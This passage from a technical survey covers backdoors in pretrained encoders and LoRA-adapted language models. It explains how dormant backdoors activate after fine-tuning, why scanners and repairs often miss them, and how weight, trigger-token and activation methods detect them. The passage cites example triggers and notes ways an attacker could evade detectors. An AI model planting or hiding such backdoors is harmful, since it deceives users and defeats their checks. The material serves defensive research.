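| CLIP, lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17) | 12.90 | 73.30 | 99.27 |

The first row is the clearest case, but before fine-tuning the model classified only about 2% of RESISC images correctly, so its low ASR at that point is weak evidence of safety. A model that can't yet do a task may miss the attacker's answer for the same reason it misses the correct one. The Camelyon17 figures are even harder to interpret, because with only two classes the conventional ASR can be high without a working backdoor.

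The backdoor still had an ASR of 55.29% when the user had about 200 times as much clean house-number data as the attacker. It also worked when the user's data came from a different collection than the attacker's. After fine-tuning on UC Merced, a different set of aerial photographs, the ResNet-50 models had a flip rate of 87.46%. Adapting a ResNet-18 with LoRA also activated the backdoor, with an ASR of 54.98%, although this was a single run.

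The attacker must anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks. Even a change of visual style can defeat it. The flip rate for the digit "2" was 45.22% on house numbers, but 0.04% when the user fine-tuned the same encoders on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The backdoor also disappeared when the user's data happened to include correctly labelled clean copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned. When the data included copies of only a quarter or half of them, the results varied widely from run to run.

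The MNIST result is a problem for anyone who checks encoders for others, such as a site that hosts them. Even if the host fine-tunes an encoder on MNIST and finds no backdoor, someone who uses the same encoder to read house numbers may still get a backdoored classifier. A clean result therefore applies only to the task tested and perhaps similar ones.

### What scanners found before and after

Jin and colleagues ran two standard scanners on five backdoored ResNet-50 models before and after fine-tuning on RESISC. Neural Cleanse flagged none before fine-tuning and one afterwards, but it identified the wrong classes for that model. DECREE, which looks for a small pattern that gives different images nearly the same feature vector, flagged none at either stage. Neither scanner raised a false alarm on ten clean models.

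CLIP-Inspector, which reconstructs a trigger using images from outside the task, did much better on CLIP, flagging all five backdoored models. Its repair then reduced the ASR to 2.15%, close to the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes, and left clean accuracy at 95.07%.

These samples are small. With 95% confidence, no detections in five models rules out only a true-positive rate above 45%, and five detections in five rules out only a rate below 55%. The CLIP-Inspector results also include no clean CLIP models, so a scanner that flagged every CLIP model would have the same five out of five, though the successful repair suggests that CLIP-Inspector found something real. The method is specific to CLIP, so someone using a ResNet-50 can't switch to it.

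The rise in ASR is therefore a stronger reason to scan again after fine-tuning than these scanners' performance is. Once a backdoor is active, its trigger changes the model's output, and a scanner can search for that change. Neural Cleanse and DECREE still failed to find the backdoor, so even two clean scans leave considerable doubt.

### A repaired model needs another scan

Finding a backdoor usually leads to an attempt to remove it, which changes the weights again. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. TrojAI compared repairs using its fidelity score:

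$$\mathrm{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\mathrm{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\mathrm{before}}}.$$

A perfect repair scores 1 because it reduces the ASR to zero and keeps all the accuracy. For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

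Jin and colleagues tried Fine-Pruning, which removes the parts of a network that are least active on clean inputs. On their fine-tuned ResNet-50 models, it cut the ASR from 87.05% to 20.13%, but accuracy fell from 92.87% to 61.69%. The fidelity is

$$\frac{87.05-20.13}{87.05}\times\frac{61.69}{92.87}\approx 0.77\times 0.66\approx 0.51.$$

Few users would accept such a loss of accuracy, and the natural remedy is more training on clean data. This brought accuracy back to 92.38%, but the ASR also rose to 47.63%:

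$$\frac{87.05-47.63}{87.05}\times\frac{92.38}{92.87}\approx 0.45\times 0.99\approx 0.45.$$

The fidelity fell by only 0.06, although the attack now worked more than twice as often. Because the score is a product, a gain in accuracy can hide most of a loss in security. A repair that removes the backdoor but halves the accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that keeps all the accuracy but leaves half the ASR. Fidelity should therefore be reported with the ASR and accuracy.

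Averages over many models can also mislead, because TrojAI sets the ASR part of a clean model's score to 1, as there is no backdoor to remove. In a snapshot of the programme's language-model leaderboard, the top repair had an average fidelity of 0.52, but the average ASR after repair was still 66%. For image classifiers, a simple pruning method also scored 0.52, while the best method that Reese and colleagues compare with it scored 0.97. TrojAI calculated these scores on the repaired models as submitted, without further fine-tuning.

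Other repairs that Jin and colleagues tried were also unstable. MIMIC trains the suspect model to imitate the features of a reference encoder, either a known clean encoder or a pruned substitute. MARTINI reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to give correct labels when that trigger is present. The table shows the ASR in per cent right after each repair and again after more fine-tuning on clean data.

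| Repair | Straight after | After clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-Pruning, dormant backdoor | 0.16 | 60.46 |
| Fine-Pruning, active backdoor | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, dormant backdoor | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, dormant backdoor | 3.80 | 47.49 |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, active backdoor | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MIMIC with a pruned reference, active backdoor | 2.89 | 25.06 |
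| MARTINI, active backdoor | 99.85 | 81.50 |

The rows for dormant backdoors are the most misleading, because the ASR was close to zero both before and after the repair. MIMIC worked best with a clean reference encoder, but someone who has one could build on that encoder instead. MARTINI had almost no effect on the ASR, perhaps because it reconstructed the wrong trigger.

Repairing a backdoor can also lower clean accuracy. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), two repair methods reduced average clean accuracy to 54.6% and 64.5%, while pruning methods preserved it but left an ASR of about 32%. An average can hide serious damage to one class, so *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing each class's accuracy before and after the repair.

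### Testing whether the backdoor is really gone

Measuring how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor is a harder test than clean fine-tuning. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained repaired image classifiers on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger. Two of the best repair methods had made the ASR very low, but retraining raised it by an average of about 82 percentage points for one and 85 for the other. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, which suggests that the repaired models still contained much of the backdoor.

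Models repaired with the real trigger and correct labels also resisted relearning. This is a good reason to look for the real trigger, since a repair based on the wrong one may not last. Min and colleagues proposed a repair called PAM that doesn't need the exact trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) confirmed that PAM resists relearning for some attacks, but found it unreliable for others.

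The comparison with a clean model is essential because clean models can learn backdoors too. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, repaired language-model adapters until their ASR was 0%, then retrained them on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, ASR was back to between 92% and 100% for most of the repair methods they tested. The clean base model was at 0% after one epoch but reached 100% after two. A tester who measured ASR only after the second epoch would have seen no difference between a badly repaired model and a clean one.

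This test requires the trigger, and outside the laboratory the user has at best a reconstructed candidate. If that candidate is wrong, an ASR that stays low is not evidence about the real backdoor. Any user with clean data can instead fine-tune the model further on it and scan again, though this is a weaker test.

### When to scan

A practical procedure has three stages.

1. **Scan the download before building on it.** This can catch backdoors that are already active, including some that fine-tuning would later erase. Rejecting the file at this point also saves the cost of adapting it.
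2. **Scan the finished model after adaptation.** By now a dormant backdoor may be active, and poisoned fine-tuning data may have added a new one. Each model built from the same encoder needs its own scan, because the outcome depends on the task and on which weights the user changed.
3. **Scan again after any repair.** If the repair is followed by more training to restore accuracy, the scan must come after that training. The user should also remeasure the flip rate of any trigger that an earlier scan recovered.

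Repeated scans produce more false alarms. If the scan at each of the three stages has a 5% false-positive rate and the scans are independent, a clean model has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Scans of related models probably share some errors, so the real figure may be lower. An alarm at any stage should lead to a check of the candidate trigger on fresh inputs rather than automatic rejection of the model.

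The available checks depend on what the person doing them has.

| What the checker has | Checks this permits | What these checks can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Accuracy by class; flip rate of suspected triggers; some tests of arriving inputs | Triggers that nobody thinks to try |
| Model weights | Statistical analysis of the weights, usually against reference models | Backdoors unlike those in the reference models |
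| Weights and clean data | Trigger inversion; flip rate of the recovered trigger; repair and retesting | Triggers that the search cannot find |
| Weights and fine-tuning data | A search for poisoned examples using the model's activations | A backdoor inherited from the encoder or base model |
| Fine-tuned weights and the base model | A comparison of weights and outputs before and after fine-tuning | A backdoor that was already in the base model |

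Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when the models all came from one known base model, because a detector could examine just the changes made in fine-tuning. A user who does the fine-tuning should therefore keep the original copy of the base model. Someone who receives a finished model should ask exactly which base model and version it came from.

Computing power is another constraint. Trigger inversion normally computes gradients through the whole network to measure how small changes to the input affect the output. Zhang and colleagues point out that users who train only a head often lack the memory to do this for a large encoder. They may also have no clean data beyond their own training set, which could contain poisoned examples. Even with the weights, these users may need someone else to run the scan.

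## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Someone who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each weight matrix, the difference

$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{suspect}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$$

is exactly what fine-tuning changed. If poisoned fine-tuning data planted a backdoor, the changes that produce it are somewhere in these differences. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the subtraction cancels it out, so the methods below all assume a trustworthy base or an earlier version known to be clean.

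Most of these methods never run the suspect model, so they use little enough compute to screen a whole repository of shared files. They also don't require a guess about the trigger. Detection is still difficult because most of the weight change $\Delta W$ comes from learning the ordinary task.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Two networks trained from scratch can behave almost identically and still have very different weights, because training starts from random values and can end at many different solutions. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also moves their weights to other positions in the matrix without changing the network's output. Comparing the weights of two separately trained networks position by position is therefore nearly meaningless.

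Models fine-tuned from the same base model keep its neuron order and usually stay close to its weights, so an unusual change is easier to spot. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever possible, partly because those models were harder for detectors that analyse weights.

The order of a network's units can strongly affect one of the programme's simpler detectors, which runs a logistic regression on the individual weights that best separate known clean models from known backdoored ones. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, its AUROC was only 0.54. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, which removed the effect of unit order, raised it to 0.87. On street-scene classifiers from a TrojAI round, where models typically started from pretrained networks, sorting lowered AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, presumably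 because the positions already matched across models and sorting discarded that information.

Subtracting a reference model raised this detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering and from 0.97 to 0.99 on image recognition, but made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. In one object-detection round, AUROC was near 0.5 with or without the subtraction, while the best competing detector reached 0.93. A given statistic may therefore fail to detect a backdoor even when the two models share a starting point.

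### Weight statistics and a trained classifier

The usual pipeline summarises the weights before comparing them:

1. For each layer or channel, compute simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights. Add norms, which measure a matrix's overall size, and singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along its main directions.
2. Do the same for many models already known to be clean or backdoored.
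3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart, and apply it to the suspect.

The statistics can describe either the weights themselves or their difference from a reference. Reese and colleagues give these results for one such pipeline:

| TrojAI round | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Malware detection I | 0.99 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 |
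| Language | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 |

In most rounds, scanning all the models took between 9 and 50 minutes. Object detection took about 34 hours because the detector computed many more features, including singular values for a large number of layers.

The two malware results of 0.99 provide little evidence about large networks. The models in the first malware round had between two and seven layers and took as input 135 numbers describing a PDF file. If the rounds are numbered by date, the third malware round, where AUROC fell to 0.72, probably used the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks.

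A more direct test kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed and varied the size of the network. Detection was less accurate for larger networks. One explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes. Another is that a larger network produces more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. The test doesn't separate these explanations, and Reese and colleagues also warn that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

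Training a classifier to detect backdoored models requires example models labelled clean or backdoored. TrojAI could give its teams large sets of these, but an ordinary user would have to train them. The classifier may also miss backdoors unlike those in its training set.

Another TrojAI method examines only the last layer of a classifier and can work without labelled models. This layer has one row of weights for each class, and the method adds up each row. If a trigger makes the model assign every kind of image to one class, the model must link a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. When the features can't be negative, as in most common image networks, this tends to give the target class an unusually large sum. The method checks for such a sum with Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. However, natural variation between the rows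 differs by architecture and dataset, so choosing a good threshold may again require known clean and backdoored models.

### Screening adapters

A LoRA file already contains the weight difference, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights. For each matrix changed by fine-tuning, the file stores two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the change is $\Delta W = BA$.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. They look at one layer of the language model and at the four matrices in its attention block, which moves information between tokens. These are the query, key, value and output matrices. For each of them they compute five statistics of $\Delta W$:

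- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$;
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries;
- the share of the largest singular value in the total, $E=\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$;
- the entropy $H=-\sum_j\pi_j\log\pi_j$, where $\pi_j=\sigma_j/\sum_i\sigma_i$, which is low when a few singular values dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme.

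The reasoning is that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears, and a simple rule may add one dominant direction to the update. For an update with four equal singular values, $E$ is 0.25 and $H$ is 1.39. If the values are instead 7, 1, 1 and 1, $E$ rises to 0.70 and $H$ falls to 0.94.

For each of three base models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B), the researchers trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, holding back a fifth of them to set the threshold. Each classifier then correctly labeled all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

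The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate at 5.8%. The test conditions were also similar to the training conditions. Both sets of poisoned adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the clean test adapters came from datasets that were also in the training set. The researchers assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector. Adapters submitted to a repository by thousands of strangers would vary much more.

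The most useful statistic also depended on the base model. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis alone had an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy was best at 0.82. The two measures of overall size, $\sigma_1$ and the Frobenius norm, were the weakest on all three models. Each base model therefore needs its own detector and its own 500 labelled adapters.

### A perfect score that did not carry over

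In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested a weights-only detector on two Qwen 2.5 models. Its AUROC was 1.00 on the model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on the one with 7 billion, a drop that Khilar warns about.

Lelle's adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. In the poisoned versions, a phrase citing a technical standard makes the classifier label a malicious prompt harmless. The detector computes the size of each update, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix,

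$$n=\frac{\lVert BA\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}\,d_{\mathrm{out}}}},$$

and then takes the standard deviation of $n$ over all 196 matrices that the adapter changes. A high value means that fine-tuning changed some matrices much more than others.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Range for clean adapters (×10⁻⁵) | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
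| Range for poisoned adapters (×10⁻⁵) | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average rise due to poisoning (×10⁻⁵) | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (×10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the larger one. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. All the 7B adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and all those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42, whether they were clean or poisoned. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70 on the 7B adapters.

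The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector because some of the 7B adapters barely had a backdoor. Three were trained on only three poisoned examples and had an average ASR of 6%, and another three were trained on five and averaged 26%. Excluding these six would still leave a poor result, because the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had an average ASR of 96% but an average score of 6.13, the same as the clean adapters' average.

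Model size may not be the only reason for the failure. The standard deviation of $n$ also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.56. The average of $n$ separated the clean and poisoned Llama adapters perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the test had only three adapters of each kind and 19 statistics to choose from. A useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones by chance 1 time in 20.

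Thresholds don't carry over between adapter ranks either. The rank sets how many independent directions an adapter can change. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8, and every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. This is easier to fix, since the adapter's configuration file normally lists the rank, and someone with clean adapters of the same rank can set a new threshold.

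Lelle's best statistics for detecting backdoors measured the size of the updates, while measures of how far one singular value dominates were close to useless, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The clean adapters may explain the difference. Lelle trained all of them on one task with one recipe, so a small increase in size was noticeable. The other study's clean adapters came from eight datasets, and the size of an update probably varied with the task. The two studies also examined different matrices. Lelle included the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and found the largest increases there.

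A reviewer can miss backdoors when a summary of the weight changes focuses on the wrong matrices. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed a one-page summary of each weight change and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones. Given the same kind of summary for LoRA adapters, it flagged none of the 48 backdoored ones, although their backdoors worked. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the summary's table for the feed-forward blocks was empty. When the reviewer instead saw a comparison of the model's outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48, with one false alarm among 48 clean adapters.

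### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar's method returns a candidate word from the trigger, which gives the user something specific to test next, unlike a suspicion score. It again does this without running the suspect model, whereas existing methods for finding triggers run the model on many inputs.

The method requires the suspect's weights, its base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. One of the clean models is the reference, and in this method $\Delta W$ is the suspect's weights minus the reference's. Subtracting the reference also removes some of the changes that any fine-tuning would make.

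The idea is that training a model to react to a token must change the matrices that take that token's vector as input. A language model first turns a token into a vector called its embedding, which every layer then modifies. To estimate the vector that reaches each layer, Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". Averaging the vectors that reach layer $l$ gives $x_l[k]$, the typical input to layer $l$ from token $k$. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the results can be reused for every later suspect model.

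The next step is to compute the token's salience, which measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\bigl\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\bigr\rVert.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that multiply the layer's input. Khilar calls each group a site, and each layer has two, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by the token's vector shows how differently the suspect and the reference would process the token at that site, and the norm reduces this difference to a single number.

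Ranking tokens by raw salience doesn't work well. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore asks whether a token's score is unusual for that token. It computes the same salience for every pair of clean models (five models give ten pairs) and converts the suspect's score into

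$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_{\mathrm{null}}(k)}{s_{\mathrm{null}}(k)},$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{null}}(k)$ and $s_{\mathrm{null}}(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for token $k$ over the clean pairs. Suppose a common word has a salience of 3.0, against a clean average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z$ is only 0.5. A rare word with a salience of 1.2, against a clean average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a $z$ of 6 and ranks far higher. The method also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, so that a token whose clean scores barely vary doesn't get an enormous $z$ by accident.

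Each token's final score is its highest $z$ over the sites in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Khilar uses the maximum because a trigger may affect only one site, and an average would dilute that effect. The method skips any site that fine-tuning left unchanged, since the comparison with clean models makes no sense there. It then returns the highest-scoring token that contains only letters and has at least three of them.

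In the example with capital cities, the model's tokenizer splits the trigger "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". Without any information about the phrase or its length, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try phrases that contain the word.

Decoys in the training data, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", made "ledger" harder to find. The model still had to answer correctly after these decoys. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could easily have returned "tally" or "Basalt". Khilar also froze the embeddings during fine-tuning, which removed an easier clue that earlier methods relied on.

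The method identified a real trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, although experiments with the GPT-2 triggers later influenced the choice of layers. The method also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar left them out of the count because they had learned the main task poorly.

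In three models tested with both standardised scores and raw salience, the standardised scores identified the trigger every time and raw salience never did. In an earlier test on six triggers, clean models trained on an unrelated task worked as well as those trained on the suspect model's task. This makes the method more practical than one that needs hundreds of labelled backdoored models, though someone still has to train the clean models.

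All 14 backdoors were in models with fewer than 500 million parameters, trained on one artificial task in which an eighth of the examples carried the trigger. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knew the statistic could defeat the method without lowering the ASR.

### Finding the trigger does not locate the backdoor

Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, but the attack success rate stayed at 97%. This suggests that those weights were not essential to the backdoor.

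The likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes many layers at once and several of them learn to respond to the trigger. The scan can detect signs of this in the early matrices, but the other matrices can produce the behaviour without them. The final scan reads only some of the matrices in alternate early layers, so restoring those leaves all the other changes in place. Khilar also restored larger blocks of layers. The backdoor still worked after any four consecutive layers were restored, and disabling it required restoring 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models.

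The scan still ranked the old trigger token first in one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor after further training on clean data. A recovered token therefore only suggests a backdoor. Running the model with and without the token, preferably in an isolated environment, can show whether the backdoor still works.

A user can also defend against the backdoor without repairing the model, by deleting the recovered token from each prompt. In six models, this cut the average ASR from 100% to 5% and left clean accuracy at 88%. Editing the early layers to ignore the token cut the average ASR to 10% and lowered clean accuracy to 86%. However, the edit stays in the weights when someone passes the model on, while deleting the token protects only the systems that do it.

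### Comparing activations between versions

Someone who maintains a model for years may have a trusted earlier version, its original training data, and a new version trained on data that nobody has fully checked. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a detector designed for this case. MIST runs both versions on clean images and compares their activations, so it needs more data than a weight scan but no labelled backdoored models.

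MIST first measures what a normal update looks like. It splits the trusted training data in half, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It does this 15 times with different splits.

For each class, it then takes the clean test images that a model assigns to that class and collects the values in the last convolutional layer, before the layer's nonlinear step. It scales these values to between −1 and 1 and makes a histogram of them, which the researchers call a spectrum. Individual units can behave quite differently between training runs, but the overall distribution is more stable. The distance between a class's histograms before and after an update is a single number, so updating a ten-class model gives ten distances.

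The 15 clean updates supply an average list $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how much each distance varies and which ones tend to rise together. For a new update with distances $d$, MIST computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$D^2=(d-\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(d-\mu).$$

This gives more weight to a change in a class that is normally stable than to the same change in a class that often varies. If clean distances follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. MIST flags the update if $D^2$ is above the 99.9th percentile, which is about 29.6 for ten classes. In theory, one clean update in 1,000 should exceed this threshold.

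Pasini and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks with eight backdoor attacks and four datasets. The table shows how many models MIST flagged after a single update, and how many it flagged when an extra clean update came first. On each dataset, the false-alarm counts are the same for all eight attacks, which suggests that every attack was compared with the same ten clean models. The table therefore counts those models only once.

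| Dataset | Backdoored, one update | Clean, one update | Backdoored, extra update first | Clean, extra update first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

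After one update, MIST's average accuracy was 95%. The best of three methods that try to reconstruct the trigger reached 75%, but those methods had no trusted earlier version of the model to compare with. MIST performed worst on face images, where it missed 23 of 80 backdoored models, and on an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

The extra clean update lowered accuracy to 89%, entirely because of false alarms. MIST flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, or 15%, although its threshold should allow only 0.1%. It also caught slightly more backdoored models, 297 of 320, up from 286. The extra training may have moved all the models further from the reference, pushing more of them over the threshold, which would explain both changes. Before the update, MIST raised no false alarms on 40 clean models, but a sample that small rules out only false-positive rates above about 7%.

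The theoretical rate was doubtful from the start because fifteen clean updates are very few for estimating how 43 traffic-sign distances vary together, even with MIST's statistical correction for small samples. Pasini and colleagues recommend rebuilding the reference when new clean data become available, but they didn't test more than one extra update.

Most people who download an encoder couldn't build this reference because they don't have the provider's training data. They could instead run several clean fine-tunes from the downloaded encoder and measure how far those move. Pasini and colleagues did not test this approach.

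## Using activations to find poisoned examples and triggered inputs

MIST requires a trusted earlier version of the model so that it can compare the two models' activations. Someone who has only one model can instead compare the activations that different inputs produce in it. This can reveal poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data before the final training run, and inputs that carry a trigger once the model is in use.

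### What a trigger changes inside a model

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the trace a trigger leaves in a model's activations. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. It bases its final answer on an extra summary token, which gathers information from the whole image.

The researchers already had the triggers, so they could run each image through the model with and without one and average the difference. If $a^l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for image $x$, then over $n$ images the trigger direction is

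$$r^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a^l(T(x_i))-a^l(x_i)\bigr).$$

To test whether the backdoor depends on this direction, they took $r$ from one representative layer, scaled to length 1, and removed it from the weight matrices throughout the network:

$$W_{\mathrm{new}}=W-r\,r^{\top}W.$$

Across 33 backdoored models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The only attack that still worked used a blended trigger, a faint picture mixed into the whole image, on a dataset with 100 classes.

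Karayalçin and colleagues then added $r^l$ to the activations of clean images, one layer at a time, and counted how many images moved to the target class. For a patch in a fixed position, adding $r^l$ worked from the earliest layers. The patch always changes the same tokens in much the same way, so averaging preserves its effect.

A fixed picture blended over the whole image also left an early trace, but it was scattered because each token contains a different piece of the picture, so the model needs different features to detect the trigger in different places. Triggers that vary with the image, such as slight warping, have no common early effect, and adding the average difference in the early layers did not reproduce the full attack.

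The summary token hardly reflected any trigger in the early layers. The trigger's influence then rose sharply within two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. A detector that checks only one layer, or looks only for one unusual patch, can therefore miss some kinds of trigger. Finding $r^l$ this way requires having the trigger, so a user who does not know it needs another way to find its trace.

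### Looking for outliers in each class

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from 2018, both start by training a model on the suspect data. They then run every training example through the model, record the activations in the last hidden layer, and group them by label. A poisoned image labelled "bird" might show a truck with a trigger. If the model classifies it as a bird because of the trigger rather than wings and feathers, the activations may differ from those for real bird images.

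Activation clustering continues as follows:

1. Reduce each example's activations to a few numbers.
2. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two cluster centres.
3. If one cluster looks suspicious, usually because it is much smaller than the other, delete it and retrain.

Spectral signatures gives each example a score instead. Let $h_i$ be the activations of example $i$ and $\mu$ the average for its class. The method subtracts $\mu$ from every example in the class and finds the top singular direction $v$, along which the results vary most. The score is

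$$s_i=\bigl((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

If the poisoned examples form a distinct group, the gap between them and the clean examples is a large source of variation. The direction $v$ then points roughly across the gap, so the poisoned examples get high scores. The user deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. Users usually delete 1.5 times as many examples as they guess are poisoned. They also don't know the target class, so they delete examples from every class.

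### Creating a difference between clean and poisoned examples

These two methods depend on a separation that ordinary training happens to produce. Confusion training, or CT, tries to create one using a small set of clean images. It gives the clean images random wrong labels and trains the model on them together with the suspect data:

$$L=\lambda\,\ell(\text{suspect images, given labels})+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\text{clean images, wrong labels}).$$

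Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ balances the two sets. The wrong labels stop the model from learning what a bird looks like, but they don't contradict the rule that the trigger means "bird". CT therefore flags the examples whose labels the confused model still predicts.

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, proposed a related method that needs no labels for the clean images. ASSET trains a separate detector network by alternating between two steps. On clean images, it makes the detector's $k$ outputs $f_1,\dots,f_k$ as equal as possible by minimising their variance,

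$$L_{\mathrm{var}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(f_j(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The second step increases the loss on the suspect data. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images, including those in the suspect data. Only the second step affects poisoned images, so their loss ends up high.

This works poorly when poisoned images are rare, because the second step then acts mostly on clean ones. ASSET therefore adds a small network to pick the most suspicious images in each batch and increases the loss only on those. When 5% of the images were poisoned, this raised the true-positive rate from 39.0% to 99.5%.

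The reference set of clean images must contain no poisoned ones. ASSET worked with as few as ten clean images, but when Pan and colleagues put one poisoned image into a reference set of 1,000, the true-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten poisoned images made the method ineffective.

### Why head-only training hides poisoned examples

Pan and colleagues tested these detectors on networks trained from scratch and on pretrained networks in which they trained only the last layer. The table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images each method found in both settings when 20% of the training images carried a blended trigger.

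| Method | Trained from scratch | Only the last layer trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation clustering | 96.9 | 0.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 97.7 | 11.6 |
| CT | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| ASSET | 99.9 | 99.2 |

When the whole network learns from poisoned data, it can build features for the trigger that separate poisoned images from clean ones. A frozen encoder can't learn new features, so the head can only recombine the ones it receives, in which ordinary differences between images may hide the trigger's effect. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in both cases and found a clear boundary between poisoned and clean images after full fine-tuning, but overlapping groups when they trained only the head.

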